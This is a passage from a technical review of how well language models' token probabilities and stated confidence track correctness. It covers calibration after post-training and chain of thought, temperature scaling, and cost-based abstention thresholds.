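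Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found similarly high values for two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model 100 TriviaQA questions, had it state its confidence with each answer, and generated three more answers per question. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among the answers. The exact values are uncertain because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight. They didn't test log-probabilities.

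One weakness of stated confidence is that it depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, or asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from one. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Stated confidence is also not always the best signal on recent models. An appendix to *Why Don't You Know?* covers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, for which the researchers had no token probabilities. On single-answer questions, stated confidence had a PRR of 0.625 for GPT-5.4 and 0.478 for GPT-5.6, while the best measure of disagreement among samples reached 0.745 and 0.623.

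### Confident errors

Some wrong answers have a high probability, and the model repeats them every time it answers. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The repeated errors included the wrong boxer and a wrong account of where ambulances originated. Such errors limit how well agreement can separate correct answers from wrong ones, because they get the same agreement score as correct answers that are repeated every time. DeepSeek's AUROC therefore can't exceed 5/9 + 4/9 × 0.5, or 0.78, however well agreement identifies the other five errors. Meyer and colleagues measured 0.765.

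Three extra samples are a lenient test of consistency, though. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.70 will appear in all three 34% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a much stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if the model's greedy answer and all 15 samples have the same wrong meaning. An answer with a probability of 0.70 would appear in all 15 samples only about once in 200 attempts, while one with a probability of 0.95 would do so 46% of the time. Errors that meet this definition will therefore nearly always have a high token probability, so neither more samples nor logprobs are likely to expose them.

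Ignorance and false beliefs don't explain all such errors, because models also make them when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which the wrong answer had a high probability and low semantic entropy despite this knowledge. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9% to 43% of errors made despite having the knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. It set the cut-off for high certainty at the value that best separated wrong answers from correct ones, and the result held over a range of other cut-offs.

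Pawar and colleagues tested whether token probabilities could catch hallucinations that semantic entropy could not, because all ten responses fell into one group. On six of the seven datasets, median TopK uncertainty was higher for these hallucinations than for sound answers whose responses also fell into one group. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations had lower TopK uncertainty than the typical sound answer.

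Some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the answer key. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct. They also dropped one disputed question about the origin of French fries. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. These changes raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like a confident error, so a few bad labels can distort the result more when the model is better.

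A model can also be confident and right about a text that is misleading. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to read reports of heart scans and record how narrow each coronary artery was. Their main token measure was the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at the least certain point of the answer. Radiologists who read the same reports disagreed with Llama on 110 of 1,077 arteries. Alone, the gap was a weak predictor of these errors (AUROC 0.580). But adding it to a statistical model based on the recorded narrowing, the patient's calcium score and the artery concerned raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.862, a larger gain than Llama's own confidence ratings gave.

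The same measure barely helped to predict whether a later invasive examination would contradict the scan. The AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.625, which is within the noise. Of the 138 arteries with both a radiologists' reading and a later examination, the examination contradicted the model's entry for 42. The model had copied the report correctly for 38 of those 42. Its token probabilities reflected how hard the report was to read and were almost unrelated to whether the scan was right.

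### Ambiguous questions and questions with several answers

Low probabilities can also mislead, as when a model divides its probability among several correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* has single-answer, multi-answer and ambiguous versions of its questions. The ambiguous versions leave out a detail needed to answer them, as in a question about when "that building" was constructed. Human annotators checked that no reading was clearly the most likely. The grader counted any definite answer to these questions as wrong and a request for clarification as right. The table shows how the AUROC of the sequence probability changed.

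| Model | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer + ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.778 | 0.721 | 0.710 | 0.689 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 0.629 | 0.729 | 0.701 |

Allowing several answers weakened the confidence signals most in the two most accurate models. The score for stated confidence also fell, from 0.819 to 0.519 on Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.921 to 0.625 on GPT-4.1. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on the single-answer ones, so the drop mostly reflects correct answers that looked uncertain. A system that sent low-probability answers for review would waste much of its effort on these correct answers.

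When a question was ambiguous, the models tended to pick one reading and answer it, often assigning that answer a fairly high probability. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to provide only the answer.

For the three models that never asked, the table contains enough information to work out how the ambiguous questions ranked. An AUROC is an average over pairs, and the correct answers are the same in the first and third columns. Gemma-3-12B gave 167 wrong answers to single-answer questions and 539 answers to ambiguous ones. If a is the chance that a correct answer outranks an answer to an ambiguous question, then

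0.710 = (167 × 0.778 + 539 × a) / 706,

which makes a about 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Answers to ambiguous questions therefore did tend to have lower probabilities than correct answers. On Gemma and Llama they were harder to pick out than ordinary errors, and on GPT-4.1 they were about equally hard, which is why its AUROC hardly changed.

Whether a low probability on an ambiguous question is a false alarm depends on what the grader accepts. Pawar and colleagues used AmbigQA, a dataset that counts answers to every reasonable reading of a question as correct. One question is about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If a model splits its probability between 6 and 12, the split reflects a real ambiguity, but the low probability is a false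 alarm because either answer would be marked correct. If the grader had wanted the model to ask which country the user meant, the same low probability would have been a useful warning.

The same problem occurs with newer models. When all three kinds of question were mixed, the PRR of the sampling measure that had worked best on single-answer questions fell from 0.745 to 0.385 on GPT-5.4 and from 0.623 to 0.182 on GPT-5.6. The PRR of stated confidence fell less on these two models than it had on GPT-4.1, from 0.625 to 0.542 on GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.422 on GPT-5.6.

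## Are token probabilities calibrated, and what breaks the calibration?

Base models' token probabilities are often close to calibrated, at least when the question is in a suitable format. Post-training usually makes the models overconfident. Written reasoning can also push the probability of the final answer close to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on questions with lettered options. They found that the probabilities the largest models gave the options roughly matched how often those options were correct. This held on MMLU, TruthfulQA and even LogiQA, whose logic questions the models found hard. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the 52-billion-parameter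 model chose too rarely. The problem seems specific to that option, because the same model was well calibrated when judging a single proposed answer true or false, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

OpenAI showed in its 2023 GPT-4 report that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. A year later, Plaut and colleagues found that most of the chat models they tested were overconfident. Developers have since published very little on the subject. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open-weight models.

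### Why a base model might be calibrated

Calibration is harder to define for free text than for multiple-choice questions, because many strings can express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple define calibration for free text and suggest why base models would be calibrated in this sense.

Their definition uses a function B that sorts every possible output z to a question x into one of K classes. For a question about the capital of France, B would put "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" into the same class. The probability of class k is the total probability of its strings:

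π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k.

The most probable class, k*, counts as the model's answer, and its probability c(x) = π(k* | x) counts as the confidence. The model is calibrated over these classes if

P(k* is correct | c(x) = c) = c for every value of c.

This is the usual definition of calibration, applied to classes of answers. If the classes are the letters A to D, it is calibration of the MSP.

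The explanation starts from the loss that training minimises, which is the average negative logprob of the correct text. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 6/7, and of every other string by 4/3, would lower the confidence to 0.6 and leave the relative probabilities within each group alone. The part of the loss that depends on the split between the top class and the rest is

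−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

per question before the change and 0.673 after it. The model would save 0.023 per question without learning anything new about France or any other topic. Training pushes the loss down, so a well-trained base model should not have left such an easy saving behind.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove one part of this argument in full. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the top class by an amount that depends only on the confidence and stays within a fixed range. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes on a given set of questions exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss on those questions. They also prove a version for nearly calibrated models.

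Nakkiran and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that training leaves a base model where no adjustment that is easy for it to learn would reduce its loss by more than a tiny amount. An earlier proof supports the weaker claim that if small networks can express a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from them. That proof applies only if training reaches the minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model.

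It also matters which adjustments are easy. The one in the example changes the probabilities of whole answers, but a language model can only change the probabilities of next tokens. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the top class, given everything written so far and the token under consideration. The adjusted probability of that token is then proportional to

p(token) × (1 + (r − 1) × g),

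where r is the factor by which the adjustment multiplies the odds of the top class. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 makes r = 0.643. If the reply begins with "Paris", g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it begins with "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. If it begins with "The", and 70% of such replies go on to name Paris, the factor is 0.75. So the model needs g, and needs it from the very first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could compute the adjusted probabilities if it had g. This shows that the adjustment is simple to express, which is weaker than showing that training would learn it.

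The central conjecture of Nakkiran and colleagues is that a base model will be calibrated over a set of answer classes if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among them. Before it writes anything, the model needs some internal estimate of how often it will give each answer, such as Paris in about seven replies out of ten, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right. The questions also have to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, although Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there when the model could see the answer options.

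### Tests of the explanation

The conjecture leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning can break the calibration, because it rewards good replies instead of matching frequencies. Chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also break it, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the reasoning.

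Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia sets (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two maths sets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct). The models replied in a few words, in a full sentence or with a chain of thought. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 replies and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer.

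Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities of answer letters, and a small model may have trouble with the lettered format itself.

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. Calibration error was fairly low in the base version and in a version trained further on example replies. It was much higher in a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two replies. The explanation predicts this pattern, because training on example replies uses the same loss as base training, but the comparison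 covers only one model family.

Chain of thought broke calibration on the maths questions, making base models underconfident. Suppose 25 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 25 scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is correct, but its confidence, measured as the share of solutions that reach it, is only 0.5. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, so accuracy was close to 100% and confidence was well below it. The post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder maths set. Base models that answered immediately were calibrated on the same problems, so the maths itself did not cause the miscalibration.

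The success of the first prediction is the strongest of these results. The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or with a chain of thought, but it doesn't rule it out, so almost any outcome in those cases would have been compatible with it. A further experiment tests the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers attached small trainable modules to five base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained them to predict, immediately after a GSM8K problem, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Where the modules did this well, calibration error was low, as the conjecture implies. However, the experiment covers only one model family and one dataset, and chain-of-thought replies may differ from short ones in other ways that affect both the modules' accuracy and the calibration error.

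### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-trained models are usually used with a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. To separate the effects of the training and the template, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave MMLU questions to six base models and the post-trained version of each, with and without the template, and read the probabilities of the answer letters.

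| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
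| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. Without the template, it raised the ECE by an average of 0.131, with increases ranging from 0.023 for the large Llama to 0.322 for the small Gemma. The template added another 0.027 on average. With the template, Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.421. A model that gave every chosen answer a probability of 100% would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so Gemma 3 4B probably gave nearly all its chosen answers a probability close to 100%.

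Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined token probabilities in models from five developers by repeating OpenAI's GPT-4 analysis on four multiple-choice sets. These ranged from school-level questions to GPQA, a test of expert science. Many post-trained models, with the notable exception of Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for question after question. Calibration was much worse on GPQA and the maths questions than on MMLU.

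When probabilities bunch together like this, the ECE mostly reflects accuracy. It can be low even if the score doesn't help identify errors, as with the earlier model that gave every answer 0.7. Müller and colleagues therefore report the number of answers at each confidence level alongside the ECE. The ECE can also be low because overconfidence on some groups of questions cancels out underconfidence on others.

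Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a multiple-choice question with one of the options given as the answer, in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation. They then asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of "true", which was on average 0.158 higher when the answer was in the assistant's part. The difference was 0.181 when they asked for a percentage, and 0.268 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high" and converted it to a number.

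The researchers tested each of the four options in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The effect therefore comes from the answer's place in the conversation and doesn't depend on the model having worked it out. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking about it. Doing so lowered the ECE for the probability of "true" by an average of 0.098 across the six models.

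### Reasoning before the answer

The probability of a final answer after a chain of thought depends on the reasoning that precedes it. If r is one possible chain of reasoning, the probability of answer a to question x is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r),

summed over every chain the model might write. An interface that returns logprobs for the answer gives only P(a | x, r), for the one chain that the model did write. Suppose 60% of the chains end by concluding A and 40% by concluding B. The letter after each chain will have a probability close to 1, whichever it is, while the model's overall probability of answering A is 0.6. Sampling many chains and counting the answers recovers the 0.6.

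*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) examines this in Gemma, InternVL and Qwen models that answer questions about four sets of images, from pet breeds to university-level problems. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. Its probability for "3" rose sharply as the reasoning converged on that number, and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

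Without reasoning, scores based on the answer's tokens were often the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning, accuracy usually rose, but sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy all became worse at separating them. The drop was larger for a model trained to reason than for one only prompted to reason. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable signal and often improved. Averaging the ten samples' sequence log-probabilities did not help, because the samples can give different answers, each with a probability near 1.

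Longer chains of reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the amount of text is not what raises the probability. The reason may be that the models wrote more about harder questions. Welch and colleagues also masked parts of the reasoning, and the results fit their view that the answer is predictable because the text already contains the conclusion.

Other researchers have run into the same problem with text alone. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pre-registered plan to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but the comparison conflicted with chain of thought, because a sentence such as "the answer should be: C" strongly biases the probabilities for the letter that follows. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores computed from token logprobs during the reasoning were above 0.8 for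 right and wrong answers alike, and calibration grew worse at later steps. This evidence is weaker for the early steps, because the researchers could only check them against the final answer.

Calibration varies among reasoning models. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at length, their final probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was similar to or better than that of the base models. The difference is more closely associated with the developer than with the model's size or design, so Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods are the cause, but they could not test this without access to the training details.

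Müller and colleagues also report that agreement among sampled answers was well calibrated after long reasoning, which seems to contradict the chain-of-thought results from Nakkiran and colleagues. Part of the conflict may come from how Müller and colleagues summarise calibration, which is by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. If accuracy is 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in bins with a confidence of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the correlation is perfect, but the model is underconfident by 0.3 in every bin. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence on GSM8K. The two teams also grouped answers differently. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately. Both sets of results are compatible with using agreement to compare answers, but an agreement of 70% may not mean a 70% chance of being right.

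### Are the probabilities supposed to match?

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), questions whether this kind of overconfidence is a failure. It distinguishes three tasks that call for different probabilities, even when the possible outputs are the same.

The probability a model gives a word doesn't have to match the chance of the event the word describes, which is the number a user may want. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that continues ordinary text should write "heads" as often as people do in such passages, which may depend more on writing habits than on the coin. Language models have described bananas as green too often, for instance, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model that has to predict a toss should give "heads" a probability of 1, because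 always answering "heads" is right 70% of the time, while answering "heads" in 70% of replies is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

On this view, training a model to give the best reply should concentrate probability on its best guess, even when that guess is uncertain. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat the resulting gap between probability and accuracy as bad calibration. They recommend asking the model to write down the probability, which they call second-order prediction. If its guess has a 0.7 probability of being right, the accurate reply is then 0.7. The abstract on the conference's page for the paper, *Position*, presents this as the only theoretically sound method. The May 2026 version is more cautious and makes an exception for a separate probability estimator with its own training.

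The argument explains why post-trained models put so much probability on one answer, but a good predictor should at least choose the likelier outcome. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), the Kensho study that includes the marble example, tested this with stories about marbles, trees and random numbers. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first option named and Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the second, regardless of the numbers. The researchers had told the chat models to match their outputs to the numbers in the text, so the models were not just following a request for a best guess, and some of the mismatch is error.

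Base models are harder to judge on these stories because they often continued them with something other than the expected answers. In the marble stories, they assigned the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%.

The argument also fits base models poorly when the questions have known answers. Wagner and Abend accept that text probabilities match event probabilities if the text reports the events faithfully, but they think such text is uncommon. Quiz questions followed by correct answers come close to it. If a model can't tell which of two answers will follow a question, it minimises its loss by giving each answer the probability that it is the right one. That would explain why base models do well in the calibration tests by Kadavath and colleagues and by Nakkiran and colleagues, even though Wagner and Abend treat question answering as a prediction task.

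Asking models to state their confidence as a number has not worked reliably either. In a separate experiment on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base and post-trained models how confident they were in each of the four options in turn. For the six post-trained models with the chat template, ECE averaged 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for the probability of "true". Three quarters of the options were wrong, so the models must have given high percentages to many wrong answers. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but argue that better models can fix this, whereas a token probability would still measure the wrong thing.

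That defence of the goal is fair, but someone choosing a score today needs to know which one works on their model. A token probability can still be useful if its errors are consistent enough to correct.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by one constant T before the softmax:

p_i = exp(L_i / T) / Σ exp(L_j / T).

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers the top probability, while a T below 1 sharpens it. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest average negative logprob for the correct answers on a set of labelled questions. Changing T doesn't change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which looked very badly calibrated. Setting T to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three different tests, though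 they warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't correct.

A temperature that works on one kind of question can fail on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four post-trained models on a mixture of four multiple-choice sets. They fitted the temperature either on questions from the same mixture or on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset. The table gives the ECE.

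| Model | No scaling | T fitted on Alpaca | T fitted on the same mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The first two columns come from 3,000 test questions and the last from 2,000. With matching data, one constant removed most of Llama's and Mistral's calibration error. With Alpaca, it left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than with no correction. Jin and colleagues propose training the model towards less concentrated probabilities. Without matching data, this training lowered the ECE of all four models on the same test to between 0.038 and 0.105, but it also cut Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%.

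People often say that temperature scaling never changes a ranking. This is true of the options within one question, because dividing by a positive constant keeps the logits in order. It is not true of the top probabilities of different questions, which are what an AUROC compares. Consider two questions with four options each:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
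| 3, 2.9, −10, −10 | 0.525 | 0.487 |
| 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.575 | 0.321 |

At T = 1 the model is more confident about the question with logits 1.4, 0, 0 and 0. At T = 4 it is more confident about the other one, and the order switches at a temperature of about 1.18. If d_j is the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival j, the top probability is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j / T)).

In the first question, with logits of 3 and 2.9, the top option has one close alternative, which already has almost half the probability at T = 1, and two others with logits so low that they remain unlikely at T = 4. In the second, with logits of 1.4, 0, 0 and 0, the top option has three moderately close alternatives, which all gain a lot of probability as T rises. If the answer to the second question is right and the answer to the first is wrong, the pair counts fully towards the AUROC at T = 1 and not at all at T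 = 4.

Changing the temperature can't change how questions with only two options rank by top probability, because a larger gap between the two logits gives a higher top probability at every temperature. The ranking also stays the same if the developer leaves the logits alone and applies a strictly increasing function to the finished score, such as one that lowers every 0.9 to 0.7 and every 0.8 to 0.6. Rescaling the logits can change the ranking when questions have three or more options, so anyone who does this should measure the AUROC again.

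## When should a low token probability lead a system to abstain?

A system abstains when it declines to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, groups the reasons for abstaining under the question (it may be ambiguous or unanswerable), human values (the answer may do harm) and the model's knowledge. Token probabilities are mainly relevant to the model's knowledge. The usual method is to compute a confidence score and withhold any answer that scores below a threshold. The program around the model applies the threshold, so the method works even if the model never abstains by itself.

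### The threshold depends on the cost of an error

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns on average

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c.

This is above zero when q > c/(1 + c), so the system should answer above that value and abstain below it. The threshold is 0.5 if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (c = 1), 0.67 for c = 2 and 0.9 for c = 9. If there is no penalty for errors, the threshold is 0 and the system should always guess.

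The q in this rule is the real chance of being right, so an overconfident score can't replace it. In the earlier example, the model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, with a confidence of 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. With c = 2, all its scores are above 0.67, so the system answers everything and earns 700 − 2 × 300 = 100 points. With a threshold of 0.85, it would earn 700. A developer with some labelled questions can find that threshold by trying several and keeping the one that earns the most, which works if the score has good discrimination, even if it is poorly calibrated.

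A stricter threshold usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Answer if the score is at least | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Points, c = 1 | Points, c = 2 | Points, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 40 | 10 | −200 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 65 | 15 | 81% | **50** | 35 | −70 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 48 | **42** | 0 |
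| 0.95 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 97% | 28 | 27 | **20** |

The best threshold rises with the penalty, so a threshold fitted for one penalty is wrong for another. Of the 20 answers that score between 0.60 and 0.80, 11 are right. That is 55%, which is enough for c = 1 but below the 67% needed for c = 2. The accuracy column doesn't show this shortfall because it averages these answers with more confident ones. At a threshold of 0.60, the system is right on 81% of the questions it answers. A developer who checked only that average would accept too many weak answers when c = 2.

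Plaut and colleagues tried the method on the answers from their multiple-choice experiment. For each of the 14 models they drew 20 questions at random, picked the MSP threshold that earned the most points on those 20, and applied it to the rest. The table shows the results for c = 2, in points per 100 questions. The last column is calculated from the points and the share answered.

| Model | Points, answering everything | Points with threshold | Share answered | Accuracy, answering everything | Accuracy on answered questions |
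|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −78.5 | −6.6 | 12.7% | 40.6% | 49% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 1.5 | 9.4 | 72.5% | 67.2% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 | 38.8% | 67.3% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 57.6% | 78.4% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 | 90.4% | 86.6% | 91% |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo start with equal scores, but GPT-3.5 gains about three times as much from abstaining, as expected from its higher AUROC. Abstaining also cuts its right answers by about half, from 67 to 35 per 100 questions. Llama 2 7B improves the most, but its score remains below zero, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

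With c = 1 the gains were much smaller. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 73.3 to 73.6, and the threshold for Llama 3 70B rejected nothing. At that penalty, an answer is worth withholding only if it is more likely wrong than right, and a good model gives few such answers.

Twenty questions is very little data. GPT-4 Turbo gets about three in twenty wrong, so its threshold is based on roughly three errors. Even so, fitting on half of all the questions did only slightly better for most of the stronger models (27.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48.4 for Llama 3 70B). Ten questions were too few, since GPT-4 Turbo gained nothing and Mixtral 8x7B dropped from 7.1 to 4.9. The 20-question method also failed on some individual datasets. On ARC-Challenge with c = 1, it cut Mistral 7B's score from 41.9 to 35.2.

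### Accuracy-rejection curves and tied scores

An accuracy-rejection curve shows the trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered at every threshold. The horizontal axis is the share of answers rejected, starting with the least confident, and the vertical axis is the accuracy of the remaining answers. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarizes this in one number, where higher is better. Some researchers instead plot the error rate against coverage, where a smaller area is better. Unlike the AUROC, the AUARC depends on the model's accuracy as well as its ranking of answers by confidence, because the curve starts at the model's accuracy when it answers everything.

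The curve assumes that a developer can reject any share of the answers, but a threshold can't separate answers that have the same score. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had the open model Qwen3-32B classify 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. One threshold rejected 205 answers and left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next higher threshold rejected 345 and left 98.7%, so a developer who needed 98% had to reject another 140 answers to gain the missing 0.1 percentage points.

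Between two such points, the analyst has to decide how to draw the curve. Linear interpolation joins them with a straight line, as if every share in between were available. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next real threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five scores on four classification sets, and the choice reversed much of the ranking:

| Confidence score | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
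|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

The area under the curve stays the same for token probability because token probability hardly ever produces ties. For agreement among four samples, the area drops by 12.5 points, probably because accuracy is set to 100% by convention when every answer has been rejected. Suppose 80% of the answers share the top score and 70% of those are right. A straight line from 70% up to 100% then adds 0.8 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.12 to the area, although no threshold can tell those answers apart.

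Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation. It slightly underrates a system in the middle of the curve, where a developer could reject a random part of a tied group and get a result between the two points. But at the far end, random rejection gains nothing, and linear interpolation is wrong.

They also break the ties with token probabilities. Instead of taking a stated "95" at face value, they average over the digits the model could have written:

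Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d).

If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2 for the tens digit, and is certain of the 5, the probability-weighted score is 93. On the film reviews, this weighting increased the number of distinct scores from eight to 630 and lowered the rejection rate needed for 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%. The average AUARC was 0.736, about the same as for averaging four stated confidences, with a quarter of the compute. The method requires an interface that returns logprobs.

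### Training a model on its own low probabilities

Applying a threshold requires the score every time the model answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) use the score only once, to make training data. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA.

Each model answers a set of training questions, and the researchers record the mean logprob of the tokens in each answer. They rank the questions by this score, then set the training target to "I'm not sure" for the lowest-scoring fraction and to the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the rest. They then fine-tune the model on these targets. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the researchers must choose the size of the lowest-scoring fraction.

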